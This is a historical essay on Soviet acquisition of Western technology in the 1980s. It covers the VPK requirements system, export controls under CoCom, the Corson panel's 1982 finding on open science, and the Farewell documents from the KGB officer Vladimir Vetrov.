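# How the Soviet Union Acquired Western Technology: The Evidence on Each Channel and Its Bearing on AI

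## Through which routes could the Soviet Union obtain Western technology?

The Soviet Union drew technology from the industrial democracies, chiefly the United States, Western Europe and Japan, for most of its existence. It imported factory equipment, read scientific journals, sent researchers on exchange visits, smuggled computers and paid spies. In the years after the Second World War, it copied an entire American bomber as the Tu-4, and Soviet engineers later copied the American Sidewinder air-to-air missile as the Atoll. By around 1980, copying had become more selective. The CIA's *Summary Report on Technology Transfer to Communist Countries* (1981) described Soviet designers as adopting only the elements and engineering approaches that suited their military needs and factories. The debate over how this technology left the West, and whether openness or theft did more damage, has returned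 with artificial intelligence, as governments again worry about what rivals learn from published work and what they steal.

Officials called all of this "technology transfer". The CIA's 1981 definition covered technical journals, conversations and plant tours as well as blueprints, machinery and complete plants, so a magazine article and a stolen missile part both counted as losses.

Most public knowledge of how the Soviet effort worked comes from the US government. After two secret CIA reports and a public one in 1981 and 1982, the Office of the Secretary of Defense published the fullest account in September 1985, a white paper titled *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), which included figures from Soviet records. Although the white paper carried the Pentagon's name, Robert Gates, then the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, told one recipient of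 his *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates* (1985) that he might find "the graphics and style familiar". The CIA was therefore probably behind all four accounts, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

### The routes

The cheapest route was to read what the West published. Soviet institutes gathered Western journals, technical reports and conference papers in bulk, and later searched commercial databases for them. The CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications*, a secret report from February 1982, states that the Soviets had recently and legally bought tens of thousands of unclassified American documents on standardisation procedures for weapons, guided missiles and nuclear ordnance. Some of the documents open to Soviet readers had once been secret but had been automatically declassified after a set number of years.

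Conferences and exchanges let Soviet scientists talk to Western researchers, ask questions and see laboratories, which they could not do through publications. In a public report of April 1982, the CIA gave the example of a Soviet scientist who got himself assigned to work on fuel-air explosives during a study visit to the United States. The Congressional Research Service reprinted the report in *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982), an information pack for Congress.

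The Soviet Union legally bought Western machinery, and sometimes most of a factory. Over about seven years it equipped the Kama truck plant with more than $1.5 billion worth of American and West European production equipment and technology. In 1981 the plant was producing military-specification trucks that Soviet forces drove in Afghanistan. The sale and the use of the machines were both lawful, and the military benefited because the state could decide who got the trucks.

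Diversion is the illegal movement of unclassified but export-controlled goods to a forbidden user, and it took two forms. In the first, a seemingly legitimate buyer ordered the equipment and shipped it on. Richard Mueller, a West German trader who at one time had more than 75 firms, tried in late 1983 to move seven American VAX computers to the Soviet Union through dummy companies in South Africa and West Germany, but Swedish and West German authorities seized much of the shipment. In the second, which the CIA called in-place diversion, the goods entered the Soviet Union legally and were then passed to a forbidden user there. The Soviets bought two huge floating drydocks from the West for civilian use, took delivery of one in 1978 and sent it to their Pacific Fleet.

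The Soviet Union could intercept communications without any contact with Westerners. Its ground stations, including a large complex at Lourdes in Cuba, listened to traffic on commercial satellites, which American aerospace contractors used to send technical data. The CIA left this route out of the list it published in April 1982, so it is hard to judge how much the route contributed.

Espionage, the covert acquisition of classified or proprietary information, was the route the public knew best. William Bell, a radar engineer at Hughes Aircraft, sold more than 20 highly classified reports on American weapons to a Polish intelligence officer for $110,000 over three years. The officer worked under cover as vice president of a Polish-owned machinery firm incorporated in Illinois.

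A single project could draw on several of these routes. To equip their military microelectronics plants, the Soviets bought what Western governments allowed them to buy and filled the gaps illegally. The CIA said publicly in 1982 that this combination often gave them a complete capability. Soviet microelectronics therefore can't be clearly credited to any one route, since a production line missing one machine may be of little use.

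### How a request became an acquisition

The Military-Industrial Commission (VPK, its Russian initials) directed the collection of Western technology for weapons and weapon-making. Its full members were the ministers of the nine main defence industries, and it normally worked to keep Soviet weapons projects on schedule. Those nine ministries and three others, for the chemical, electrical and petroleum industries, could ask it for Western items.

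The cycle began with open literature. Research institutes and design bureaux searched Western publications for advances ahead of their own work, because Soviet practice was to compare every major project with the best Western technology before approving it. When a bureau found something it wanted, its ministry drew up a request. The VPK revised these requests, merged them with others and issued them as "requirements", each covering one document, one piece of hardware, or both. A requirement described the item in detail and might name the firm, or even the person, that had it.

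The VPK then ranked the entry and funded it. Code A-1 marked technology that might solve a problem in producing a future weapon, and B-1 marked technology that would save a lot of time and money in producing new ones. The money came from a central fund of roughly half a billion rubles a year, which the Office of the Secretary of Defense converted to about $1.4 billion in 1980 purchasing power. The VPK budgeted as much for some documents as for hardware. It approved over 200,000 rubles for selected research papers on American missile defence, and 170,000 for samples and documents combined on the memory components of a cruise missile's computer.

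Next it assigned the task to one or more collectors. The State Committee for Science and Technology (GKNT) usually worked in the open, but when it could not get something by open or legal means, it passed the task to the intelligence services.

The collectors sent what they obtained to Moscow, where a technical centre under the GKNT recorded it, evaluated it and distributed it to the ministries that could use it. Institutes and design bureaux reported back on the results, and the ministries sent the VPK their own evaluations. The VPK used these to compile a yearly report for the Council of Ministers and the Communist Party's Central Committee, with totals for items received, requirements filled and rubles saved. The collectors' headquarters got copies, so the report also served as a measure of their performance.

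One request from the early 1980s shows the process from start to finish. The Ministry of the Electronics Industry wanted a memory-chip tester made by the American firm Fairchild/Xincom, along with its documentation. The VPK coded the request B-1, set a spending limit of 4.5 million rubles, and assigned it jointly to the Ministry of Foreign Trade and the KGB. The two agencies obtained the tester, and Soviet engineers copied its design concepts, which saved several hundred man-years of development, according to the white paper.

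Two features of the cycle affect any statistics drawn from it. First, open literature gave design bureaus ideas about what to request, and they could learn a good deal from it without anyone filing a requirement. If an article prompted the theft of a machine, the statistics would include the machine but might omit the article. Second, the VPK's programme was only one of two. The Ministry of Foreign Trade and the intelligence services ran a separate trade diversion programme, which bought production machinery in quantity, while the VPK mostly wanted single specimens to study and copy. The white paper judged that these illegal bulk purchases were probably worth far more money than the VPK's whole effort, but shares calculated from VPK records don't include them.

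### The collectors

Soviet officials assigned requirements to spies and scientists through the same system. A National Academies panel later noted that a French counterintelligence official had published an outline of the system in 1983 under the pseudonym Henri Regnard. The white paper described it in detail in 1985.

The KGB, the civilian intelligence and security service, had a scientific department, Directorate T, with about 1,000 officers. Nearly 300 of them served abroad, where their part of each station was called Line X. Most had scientific training, and they typically worked as science attachés or trade officials. Soviet military intelligence, the GRU, had no such specialists and instead made technology part of the job of all its roughly 1,500 officers abroad, some of whom held posts with the airline Aeroflot or the Soviet merchant fleet. Both services passed requirements on to their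 East European counterparts. Polish or Czechoslovak officers seemed less threatening to Western businessmen and faced lighter travel restrictions in several countries, including the United States.

The remaining collectors were civilian bodies. The Ministry of Foreign Trade tried to fill most of its VPK assignments openly, through hundreds of trading organisations around the world, but it also let KGB and GRU officers use its offices as cover. The GKNT arranged scientific agreements with Western governments. It collected mainly openly, as did the Academy of Sciences, which ran much of the country's basic research, and a state committee for foreign economic relations. These bodies and others helped to send about 2,000 people from the Soviet bloc to the United States each year for purposes other than tourism. Civilian and intelligence collection overlapped, since the intelligence services co-opted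 many of the scientists who travelled.

### CoCom

Western governments created the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) in 1949 to try to close the trade routes, and it began work early in 1950. The National Academies' *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls* describes it as an informal body without a treaty, made up of Japan and every NATO country except Iceland. Members agreed on common lists of goods to keep from the Soviet bloc, and each enforced them through its own laws.

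The members kept three lists, covering munitions, atomic energy, and industrial and commercial goods. The third included dual-use items, which have both civilian and military applications. The CIA observed that members seldom quarrelled over the first two lists but usually quarrelled over the third, where a machine tool or a computer might be going to a tractor plant or a tank plant. They revised all three lists every three years. A firm that wanted to sell a listed item had to seek an exception through its own government, and every member had to consent. The Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* calls the arrangement a gentlemen's understanding.

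The Western export-control committee, CoCom, required unanimity, so any member could veto an exception, but nobody could force an ally to police its own exporters. Neutral countries such as Sweden, Austria and Switzerland were not members, and smugglers routed goods through them. Because CoCom dealt with the export of goods, it did little to keep published articles from reaching the Soviet Union.

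### Three questions about every item

The Soviet Union could use any of the routes with or without an intelligence officer, a point that many accounts of its programme get wrong. It is easy to confuse three separate facts about an acquisition: who collected the item, how they collected it, and whether it was open, controlled or classified. Classified items were those a government had declared secret. Controlled items were unclassified but needed an export licence or were kept private by a company. Anyone could lawfully obtain open items.

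The identity of the collector does not show whether a document's owner meant to withhold it. Suppose an American contractor writes an unclassified test report for the Air Force on a heat-resistant coating for turbine blades, and a government clearing house sells copies to the public. The Soviet aviation ministry wants the report, the VPK issues a requirement, and a Line X officer posing as a science attaché orders a copy by post. A tally by collector would count this KGB purchase alongside William Bell's radar secrets, although closing down every spy ring in America would not have kept the report from Moscow. If the contractor had instead marked the report as company property, and a visiting chemist from the Academy of Sciences had persuaded a friendly engineer to hand over a copy, no intelligence service would appear in the record, yet the Soviets would have obtained something its owner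 meant to withhold.

Soviet paperwork made it easier to confuse who collected an item with how it was collected and whether it was secret. The sample requirements printed in the 1985 white paper name the collector but have no line for the method or the item's secrecy. American officials also mixed these questions. In February 1982 the CIA told its cleared readers that the Soviet Union got the overwhelming share of militarily significant technology through clandestine acquisition and illegal trade. The public text, reprinted by the Congressional Research Service, instead attributed the overwhelming majority to the Soviet and East European intelligence services. The second claim does not establish the first, because both reports also say that the KGB and GRU collected overtly as well as covertly. The white paper credits the intelligence services with filling most of the requirements that were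 met, but estimates that about 90 per cent of the documents acquired each year were unclassified.

### Alarm in Washington, 1980 to 1982

The matter became urgent in Washington within about two years. Détente, the easing of East–West relations in the 1970s, had brought many more trade deals and scientific exchanges with the Soviet bloc, and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 those links looked like a security risk. According to a National Academies study, the United States persuaded its CoCom partners to stop granting exceptions. American officials also believed that their lead in some military technologies was shrinking, and that more of the important work was dual-use research paid for by private firms, which government secrecy rules did not cover. William Casey, the new Director of Central Intelligence, wrote to the Senate intelligence committee in October 1981 that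 its concerns were well founded. His agencies had until then treated the problem as a secondary priority at best, and he set up a Technology Transfer Assessment Center inside the CIA.

In March 1982 Lawrence Brady, an assistant secretary of commerce, publicly compared the KGB's network to "a gigantic vacuum cleaner" and said that one weakness it exploited was the academic world's wish to run itself without government regulation. By then the government was already telling university researchers on Pentagon microelectronics contracts that export rules applied to their results, refusing visits by particular foreign scientists, and having papers withdrawn from international meetings at short notice. Scientists objected, and the National Academy of Sciences convened a panel under Dale Corson to weigh the losses of technology against the drawbacks of controls. Its report, *Scientific Communication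 and National Security* (1982), concluded that universities and open scientific communication accounted for very little of the technology reaching the Soviet military.

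## What did the Corson panel conclude in 1982, and what had it seen?

The Corson panel came out of talks in March 1982 between the National Academy of Sciences and the Department of Defense, which helped pay for the study. Its 19 members reported on 30 September. Six were current or former university presidents, who had an obvious interest in keeping controls off campus. The others included William Perry, a former head of research and engineering at the Pentagon, Samuel Phillips, a former director of the National Security Agency, and several executives of high-technology firms. Corson wrote in *What price security?*, a February 1983 article, that the members were unanimous.

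The panel's charge, set out at the front of the National Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), was to compare what the Soviet military gained from research information with what it gained by other means, such as buying American hardware. The panel was also to examine closely two or three fields, such as cryptology, very fast integrated circuits and artificial intelligence.

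### The finding

The panel agreed with the government that there had been a "substantial transfer of U.S. technology" to the Soviet Union, much of it directly relevant to weapons. But in the summary of the National Academy of Sciences report, it traced "very little" of the problem to universities and open scientific communication. The panel took open scientific communication to mean both the scientific literature and direct contact between researchers at conferences, in seminars and on exchange visits.

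The panel's finding was about a share of the transfer, and the panel accepted that published basic research had added to Soviet scientific knowledge. It also accepted that more scientific information flowed to the Soviet Union than came back, which it attributed to the American lead in most fields. Corson explained that limited time and resources had confined the study to transfers from the United States, so the finding leaves out whatever Soviet scientists learned in West German or Japanese laboratories.

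The panel also said there was "serious doubt" whether the Soviets could gain significant direct military benefits from this flow in the near term. Hilts (1982), in *Panel Discounts Scientific Security Leaks*, a *Washington Post* report, took "near-term" to mean within five years.

The panel argued that published science usually lacks what a weapons factory needs. A research community can give away theory, news of who is making progress on what, equipment, and know-how (the practical skill of making a process work). Papers and conversations convey theory and news well. Know-how can seldom be conveyed in writing, and a visitor acquires it by working alongside a research team over a long period. Where research involves working out a manufacturing "recipe", the series of steps that turns a principle into a product, the panel thought the underlying science had little practical use without the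 recipe.

The panel also thought that the Soviet system made it harder to use Western science in weapons. Designers were conservative and slow to take up new science, and secrecy separated them from the researchers best able to understand Western papers. This part of the argument is weaker. The panel admitted that it had not explored a contrary view, that the Soviets redesigned their weapons more often than the Americans and so had earlier chances to put new technology into them. The Pentagon's 1985 white paper also described design bureaux searching Western literature for themselves, which suggests that designers were less separated from science than the panel supposed.

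### What the intelligence agencies showed the panel

Every panel member held or received a secret-level clearance, and the panel had three secret briefings. According to the National Academy of Sciences report, these came from the CIA, the FBI, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the Technology Transfer Intelligence Committee, which the agencies had jointly set up in 1981. Six members with the highest clearance then formed a subpanel and met intelligence officials twice more, on 5 May and 21 June 1982. They were John Deutch, James Killian, Franklin Lindsay, Wolfgang Panofsky, Samuel Phillips and Elmer Staats. The subpanel wrote a classified memorandum for the full panel, which published an unclassified version as Appendix A of its report.

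The specific evidence that they saw of Soviet collection on American campuses was almost all about bad guests. Deutch, Killian and colleagues (1982), in *Memorandum from the Intelligence Subpanel to the Panel on Scientific Communication*, sorted the visitors' abuses into four kinds, from mildest to most serious:

1. The visitor studied subjects outside the agreed field.
2. The visitor could not account for his time, or spent too much of it in the library on unrelated material.
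3. The visitor tried, with or without success, to evade the limits on his itinerary.
4. The visitor did something plainly illegal, such as making an intelligence "drop" or trying to examine secure containers.

The full panel judged one or two cases plainly illegal. The subpanel called the episodes disturbing but could not connect any of them to a significant loss or to an identifiable Soviet weapon. It also distrusted some of the evidence. A few intelligence officers treated long hours in the library as suspicious, and the members remarked that most American researchers would look suspect on their own campuses by that standard.

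The Committee on Exchanges (COMEX), an interagency body, systematically screened visitors. Since the mid-1950s it had advised the State Department on what students and scientists from Communist countries might learn. When American government money was involved, officials reviewed a visitor's research programme well before he arrived. Sometimes they refused it, but much more often they trimmed it to keep him away from sensitive work. COMEX formally reviewed about 7 per cent of the programmes it screened and judged that the rest posed no significant problem. It found significant technology transfer problems in about a third of those it reviewed and "some" concerns in perhaps half. COMEX therefore had serious worries about roughly two programmes in every 100, and it usually suggested changes and let the visit go ahead.

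These figures record the risk that officials saw before a visit, not anything that visitors took home. They also show that the exchanges were not wholly open. The subpanel gave screening part of the credit for the low losses, so "very little" describes American science when visitors from Communist countries were screened. The subpanel did not examine the effect of looser or tighter screening. The existing controls had gaps. Private sponsors were arranging more exchanges, over which the government had little influence, and East European visitors faced no travel restrictions.

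Soviet intelligence certainly used the exchanges. Several thousand Soviets entered the United States on exchanges each year. A small percentage had known intelligence links, and the subpanel reported that the number with intelligence tasks was significantly higher among the scientific exchanges. American participants also brought back significant reports on Soviet military technology.

The subpanel had less evidence on published literature. It reported that perhaps 100,000 people in the Soviet Union sifted and distributed unclassified technical material from the West and Japan, such as the reports sold by the National Technical Information Service, the American government's clearing house. The members doubted that this was an effective way to speed up technology transfer, but they had seen no meaningful intelligence on how well the Soviets moved foreign information from their collectors to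 their weapons-makers.

### Where the 70 per cent came from

Admiral Bobby Inman, the deputy director of the CIA, gave the only estimate of the relative size of the channels. He told a Senate subcommittee on 11 May that Soviet and East European intelligence services had made about 70 per cent of the Soviet acquisitions of militarily useful Western technology, through "clandestine, technical, and overt collection operations" (Inman 1982, *Statement of Admiral B.R. Inman*). He said that most of the remaining 20 to 30 per cent came through legal purchases, open publications and other Soviet organisations such as the trade ministry, and only a small percentage from direct technical exchanges by scientists and students. The subpanel attributed the statement to "one senior intelligence community official" and agreed with him about exchanges.

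Inman gave no method for the estimate and did not say whether he was counting items, documents or military value. The figure describes who collected the material, not what share of it was stolen, because Inman included overt collection and the sources he listed ranged from classified reports to open technical documents from companies and government bodies.

The distinction soon disappeared in the press. Inman had already used the figure before two House subcommittees in late March, and Hilts's *Inman Repeats Warning on Soviets, U.S. Technology* reported that he blamed 70 per cent of the outflow on "Soviet espionage activities". Whether the phrase was Inman's or the reporter's, a reader would have concluded that the Soviets had stolen more than two-thirds of what they got.

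The Corson panel made its own mistake with the small percentage. It cited Inman for the statement that only a small percentage of acquisitions came from "communications involving scientists and students". Inman was referring only to direct exchanges, and he counted open publications separately, among the larger sources of the remaining 20 to 30 per cent. A Soviet institute reading an American physics journal was receiving a communication from scientists, but Inman's small percentage did not include it. His numbers therefore support the panel on exchange visits but leave the share of publications unknown, with some of it in the 20 to 30 per cent and some in the 70.

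In March Inman told the House members that scientific papers were only a "very small part of the problem". The remark deserves some weight because it worked against his own campaign. In January he had warned scientists of a "tidal wave" of public outrage if they did not let the government review sensitive work, and in March he was still trying, as he put it, to "goad" them into acting. But Inman was the CIA's second-in-command, and he took this position publicly five weeks before the subpanel's first briefing. The panel had other material, including an analysis by the Rand Corporation, a research institute. Still, most of its evidence on losses came from the agencies whose view it was endorsing, so its agreement with them is not independent confirmation.

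### How hard had anyone looked?

The panel wrote in its National Academy of Sciences report that the intelligence agencies had shown it no documented example of a critical loss that resulted directly from open scientific communication. Some of Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger's staff had been telling him that a lot was flowing out of the universities, but Corson told the *Washington Post* that "there is simply no evidence for that".

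A failure to find losses is good evidence that there were none only if the search would probably have found them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability of a loss is 50 per cent before anyone looks. If a search that would catch a real loss 80 per cent of the time finds nothing, the probability falls to about 17 per cent. If the search would catch a real loss only 10 per cent of the time, the probability falls only to about 47 per cent. In general, with a starting probability *p* and a detection rate *d*, the probability of a loss after an unsuccessful search is *p*(1 − *d*)/(1 − *pd*).

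Much therefore depends on how hard the agencies had looked. Deutch and colleagues acknowledged that intelligence work had not specifically focused on open communication and had given priority to the larger channels. The interagency committee on technology transfer had received its assignment only in late 1981. When the Corson panel wrote its report, the committee was still mostly gathering incidents, and nobody had organised them to show how much each channel contributed. Morgan (1982), in *Stolen U.S. Technology Boosts Soviet Strength, Report Says*, reported that Inman had admitted to the Senate that the CIA was in the early stages of examining the problem and that the government had only piecemeal evidence of what the Soviet military had obtained.

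Visitors from Communist countries were the exception. COMEX had been active for more than 25 years, and the agencies had recorded a good deal of misconduct but no case of significant damage. That is fair evidence that the damage was small. Nobody had searched for losses through journals and published reports in the same way, so finding none there is much weaker evidence.

Losses through publications would also have been harder to find. The subpanel called its task a "needle in the haystack" problem, because every militarily important loss that anyone had specifically traced had come through some other channel. Smuggling a machine leaves an invoice and a shipping record, and sometimes leads to a prosecution, but a Soviet engineer who reads an article leaves nothing for an American investigator to find. Inman also told the senators that the Soviets collected anything public that would help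 them target their espionage. In such cases investigators would probably record only the theft.

To prove that a channel did harm, an analyst would have to trace an item through four steps listed by the panel: the attempt to get the information, its transfer, its absorption into Soviet technology, and the resulting gain in military strength. The analyst would have to do this in enough cases to justify a general conclusion. The panel judged the evidence fairly extensive on attempts, incomplete on absorption and largely fragmentary on military gains. It conceded that its negative finding was "open to varying interpretations".

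Even so, the panel was comparing open science with other channels, and the losses through those channels were large. The panel reproduced a list from the public CIA report that the Congressional Research Service reprinted. It described hundreds of pieces of Western chip-making equipment in Soviet hands, covering everything from pulling crystals to final testing. To match that, open science would have had to supply a great deal of militarily useful material without anyone noticing, and of a kind that papers rarely contain. The panel's argument about know-how therefore supports its conclusion better than the absence of cases does. "Very little" is well supported for exchange visits and plausible for published work, though in 1982 nobody had tested it for published work.

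Mitchel Wallerstein, a consultant on the panel's staff, was less reassuring about the exchanges two decades later. Wallerstein (2003), in *Remarks for the NAS/CSIS Meeting on "Scientific Openness and National Security"*, recalled that the Soviets had sent agents to scientific meetings and placed supposed students on campuses. He said American intelligence had documented these efforts well and that they were "in some cases fairly successful". He named no cases, and getting information does not guarantee a better weapon. He still thought the panel had been right about keeping campuses open.

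The subpanel also warned that a lack of detected losses in the past did not prove there would be none in the future. The intelligence agencies believed that Soviet interest in universities was rising because Soviet collectors had been paying more attention to newly emerging technologies, American universities were doing more work on production processes, and tighter controls elsewhere would push collectors towards the campuses. The panel was not persuaded. It argued that the military benefits of basic science would arrive late, that the Soviets could probably get the same science from other countries by then, and that the other channels were a long way from closing. But it declined to forecast what share of future losses would come through open science.

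### When the finding would stop holding

The panel did, however, describe the kind of research for which it would accept restrictions. It recommended no limits on access or communication in any area of university research, basic or applied, unless the technology met all four of these criteria:

1. The technology is developing rapidly, and the time from basic science to application is short.
2. It has identifiable direct military applications, or it is dual-use and involves techniques of processing or production.
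3. Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
4. The United States is the only source of information about it, or the other friendly countries that could supply it have controls at least as secure.

The panel presented these as guidelines for officials, but they also describe when its reassurance would fail. It had argued that basic science takes a long time to become a weapon, which is untrue in a field where discoveries reach the factory quickly. It had argued that published results lack know-how, but research on production processes itself creates know-how. Its doubts about Soviet designers would not matter for a technology they could use at once. And if the United States was the only source, the Soviets could not get the same science elsewhere.

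Few fields passed all four tests. Research on monoclonal antibodies, which are laboratory-made versions of immune system proteins, was moving fast and might soon find uses, but the panel saw no way for it to produce a significant military advance. Aerodynamics had obvious military importance but was mature and changed slowly. The panel's main example of a field that might qualify was part of microelectronics, where university research was starting to merge with industrial process technology. It called such cases "gray areas", too sensitive to leave entirely open but not sensitive enough to classify.

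For gray areas, the panel accepted two limits, both to be written into research contracts in advance. The government could bar citizens of designated countries from taking part in particular projects it funded, although they could still enter the buildings and attend classes. It could also ask to see certain manuscripts when researchers submitted them to a journal, and it would have 60 days to seek changes but no power to order them. Corson said the danger came from a suspect visitor's long immersion in a research programme rather than a casual look at equipment or data.

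The emphasis on know-how came partly from the Pentagon. An earlier Defense Science Board task force, led by Fred Bucy, the president of Texas Instruments, had urged the government to concentrate its export controls on design and manufacturing know-how instead of finished products (Wallerstein 1982, *The Historical Context of National Security Concerns About Science and Technology*).

The criterion about near-term military benefit is the hardest to apply. An official would need to know how quickly Soviet industry could put a technology to use, but the panel had just reported that the evidence on how well the Soviets absorbed technology was fragmentary and conflicting. The criteria also set no thresholds, so someone would have to decide how short a time to application counts as "short".

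### How the Pentagon replied

Defense officials approved of the panel's principles but found them hard to apply. In April 1983 a forum of university presidents and Pentagon officials endorsed a paper recommending that Pentagon policy on academic science follow those principles, according to Physics Today's *Stifling scientific communications to protect US technology*. Meanwhile, a group inside the Pentagon was drawing up guidelines for reviewing research papers. Its key reference was the Militarily Critical Technologies List, a classified document of about 700 pages that the Corson panel had judged useless for guiding controls on scientific communication.

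By March 1984 the Pentagon was proposing to go further than the panel had. Under the plan described in Physics Today's *Pentagon lowers heat on science secrecy*, officials would see papers on sensitive basic research 60 days before they were submitted to a journal, and could only ask for changes. They would see papers on sensitive applied research 90 days before submission and could block publication. The presidents of Stanford, Caltech and MIT replied that their universities could not accept contracts that made publication subject to government approval. Richard DeLauer, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, thought restricting unclassified research was "crazy". On 24 May his deputy Edith Martin told a House hearing that the government would control fundamental research only by classifying it.

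Leo Young, who directed research and laboratory management at the Pentagon, argued that the criteria for the panel's middle way were "excellent conceptually but impractical" because they left too much to the discretion of military contract officers. He had also observed that the Pentagon's programme staff were more comfortable with processes and products than with basic science. His objection was administrative, and none of the officials quoted in Physics Today cited a case of military damage done through open science in reply to the panel.

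Corson himself told the same hearing that the middle category might have to be dropped. Agencies kept extending it to new areas, which they labelled "critical", "sensitive" or "emerging". He said that if this continued, the only workable choice would be between fully open and classified research.

Wallerstein and Lawrence McCray, who had directed the panel's staff, reviewed events since the report and concluded that matters had got worse. They noted that the Pentagon was still forcing authors to withdraw papers from conferences. They wrote that the government had no reliable way to make a "net assessment" of the damage from open scientific communication and was changing policy based on incomplete and possibly erroneous information. That criticism weakens the case for new controls, since officials could not show the harm they wanted to prevent. It also weakens the panel's reassurance, which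 depended on the same missing assessment. The VPK's yearly reports in Moscow were the closest thing to such an assessment.

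## What are the Farewell documents, and how reliable are they?

The West learned what was in the VPK's yearly reports through Vladimir Vetrov, an engineer and KGB officer in Directorate T. In 1981 and early 1982 he passed thousands of internal papers to French counterintelligence, which gave him the codename Farewell. Much of what the US government published in 1985 about the Soviet programme appears to come from those papers.

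### Vetrov and the French

The KGB sent Vetrov to Paris in 1965 to obtain technology. In the summer of 1970 he crashed his car while drunk and called Jacques Prévost, a manager at the French electronics firm Thomson-CSF, who helped him hide the accident from Soviet officials. Oleson (2024) writes in *Farewell Dossier* that Prévost also worked for the DST, the French counterespionage service. The DST tried and failed to recruit Vetrov, according to *Affaire Farewell* (2021), an account by AASSDN, an association of French intelligence veterans.

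The KGB later brought him home early from a posting in Canada and gave him a desk job in Moscow. Gus Weiss, an economist on the staff of the US National Security Council, was one of the first Americans to read the papers. His *Duping the Soviets* (1996) describes Vetrov's job as evaluating the intelligence that Directorate T collected. Some retellings give him a higher position, such as Executed Today's *1985* (2013), a blog post about his death that puts him in charge of the whole directorate. The evaluation job was ideal for a spy, because top-secret files normally locked in separate departments' safes spent a few days in his office on their way to senior officials.

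In 1980 Vetrov contacted Prévost and offered to work for the DST. The DST handled security inside France and was poorly equipped to run an agent in Moscow, but Vetrov chose it because he believed the KGB had penetrated the French foreign intelligence service. He handed over the first documents in March 1981, according to AASSDN's *Farewell* (2021), a notice of a book by people who took part in the operation. His first contact was a French businessman. The second was a French military attaché, whose wife swapped shopping baskets with Vetrov in a Moscow market.

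Vetrov never asked for money or for a new life in the West, so he had no obvious reason to invent documents. Weiss thought he acted out of conviction. But Sergei Kostin, a Russian journalist who worked from a summary of the KGB's investigation, found nothing in Vetrov's behaviour to suggest he was secretly fighting communism. Vetrov also had grievances. His superiors had ignored a report he wrote on improving the directorate's work, and one DST officer believed he resented not being promoted.

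The deliveries stopped in February 1982, after Vetrov stabbed his mistress, a KGB secretary, and killed a man who came upon them. A court sentenced him to 12 years. The DST learned of his arrest only that autumn, from the Americans. Weiss dates his execution to 1983, Oleson to January 1983 and Executed Today to 23 January 1985. According to AASSDN, the KGB discovered his treason only after April 1983. If so, the January 1983 date is impossible, and 1985 is the most likely.

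### What he handed over

Weiss and AASSDN put the collection at about 4,000 documents, while Oleson puts it at about 4,000 pages, which would be much smaller. Only extracts are public, so outsiders cannot tell which figure is right.

The papers included lists of what the Soviet ministries wanted and had not yet received. Directorate T's summary reports covered its goals, achievements and failures. The VPK's yearly reports, which also went to KGB headquarters, covered all the collectors. Vetrov also supplied some of the Western technical reports that the KGB had obtained. Many of these reports carried their date and place of origin, which helped investigators work out who had leaked them.

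Vetrov also gave the French the names of Line X officers. Weiss counted more than 200 of them in ten KGB stations, and more than 100 leads to people they had recruited. AASSDN counts 222 officers under diplomatic cover and another 70 clandestine agents of Directorate T. Vetrov did not know who the KGB's Western sources were, and could only help the French narrow the search.

### Paris tells Washington

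About 70 per cent of the information concerned the United States. François Mitterrand, who became president of France in May 1981, had chilled relations with Ronald Reagan by bringing Communist ministers into his government. He told Reagan about the source in private at the Ottawa summit that July, and the papers then went to the CIA through Vice President George Bush. The CIA may already have known about the source, since Oleson and AASSDN both report that it supplied Vetrov's camera. AASSDN adds that at first only the Americans could develop the film, but neither account says when the CIA gave this help.

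Weiss read the papers in October and November 1981. He had suspected for years that the Soviets had a master plan for collecting technology, but intelligence officials had told him there was no evidence of one. He credits Farewell with moving the subject to the top of the agenda overnight. The timing fits his account, since William Casey made his admission of neglect to the Senate that October.

Western governments used the names to dismantle Line X. In April 1983 France expelled 47 Soviet diplomats. Oleson reports that other countries expelled another 150 officers over the following year and that the KGB hurriedly recalled 200 more. Together, these expulsions roughly match Weiss's total of about 200 officers and sources expelled or compromised. The 200 recalls are harder to believe, because they would bring the total to almost 400, and Directorate T had fewer than 300 officers abroad, according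 to the 1985 white paper.

Weiss overstated the damage when he called the expulsions a mortal blow to Soviet technology collection. Most of the names came from the KGB's own files, and some GRU officers escaped exposure. Smuggling also continued. The National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem*, part of a 1987 study of export controls, describes a shipment of computers worth tens of millions of dollars, apparently bound for the Soviet Union, that investigators uncovered in July 1986.

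### How the contents became public

The French published first, almost two years before the Pentagon's white paper. In December 1983 the head of the DST's Soviet section wrote an article in the journal *Défense Nationale* describing what the service had learned. This is almost certainly the article signed with the pseudonym Henri Regnard.

Meanwhile, American officials released figures without naming their source. *Moscow's Technology Parasites* (Air & Space Forces Association, 1984) reported that US intelligence had identified more than 30,000 pieces of hardware and well over 400,000 technical documents that Soviet officers had acquired in five years. The September 1985 white paper attributed its statistics only to information "obtained directly by the United States and Allied countries".

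Yves Bonnet, who then ran the DST, wanted *Le Monde* to publish the Farewell story as a warning to Soviet intelligence, but French television got it first. Oleson places these leaks before the *Défense Nationale* article, whereas Weiss dates them to 1985. Weiss's date is more likely because Bonnet lost his post in July 1985, apparently over his handling of the affair.

The National Academies panel said openly in 1987 that the white paper contained Farewell's information. That year the British economist Philip Hanson also published a study of the new evidence, *Soviet Industrial Espionage*. Marcel Chalet, the DST chief who had organised the operation, published his account in 1990, and Weiss, who had also handled the case, published an article in a CIA journal in 1996. Kostin's *Bonjour Farewell* came out in Paris in 1997, and he later expanded the story in a book with Eric Raynaud. These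 later works are mostly about Vetrov and the operation, so readers still depend on the white paper and the 1987 panel for the statistics.

### Which figures rest on the papers

The panel listed several figures from a VPK report for the 1976–1980 five-year plan. The VPK counted more than 3,500 requirements, half of the total, as fully met in those years and forecast more than 5,000 for 1981 to 1985. The report also included the intelligence services' share of the requirements met and how much the ministries saved on research. These figures can be traced to Soviet records with the most confidence.

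The white paper's figures for the early 1980s are less certain. Vetrov delivered nothing after February 1982, so his papers could cover 1980, 1981 and at most a few weeks more. According to the white paper, over 5,000 Soviet military projects a year benefited from Western technology in the early 1980s. If that figure comes from Vetrov, it rests on one or two years of data. Otherwise the United States had another source. The totals published by the Air & Space Forces Association have the same problem, because they cover five years ending in 1982.

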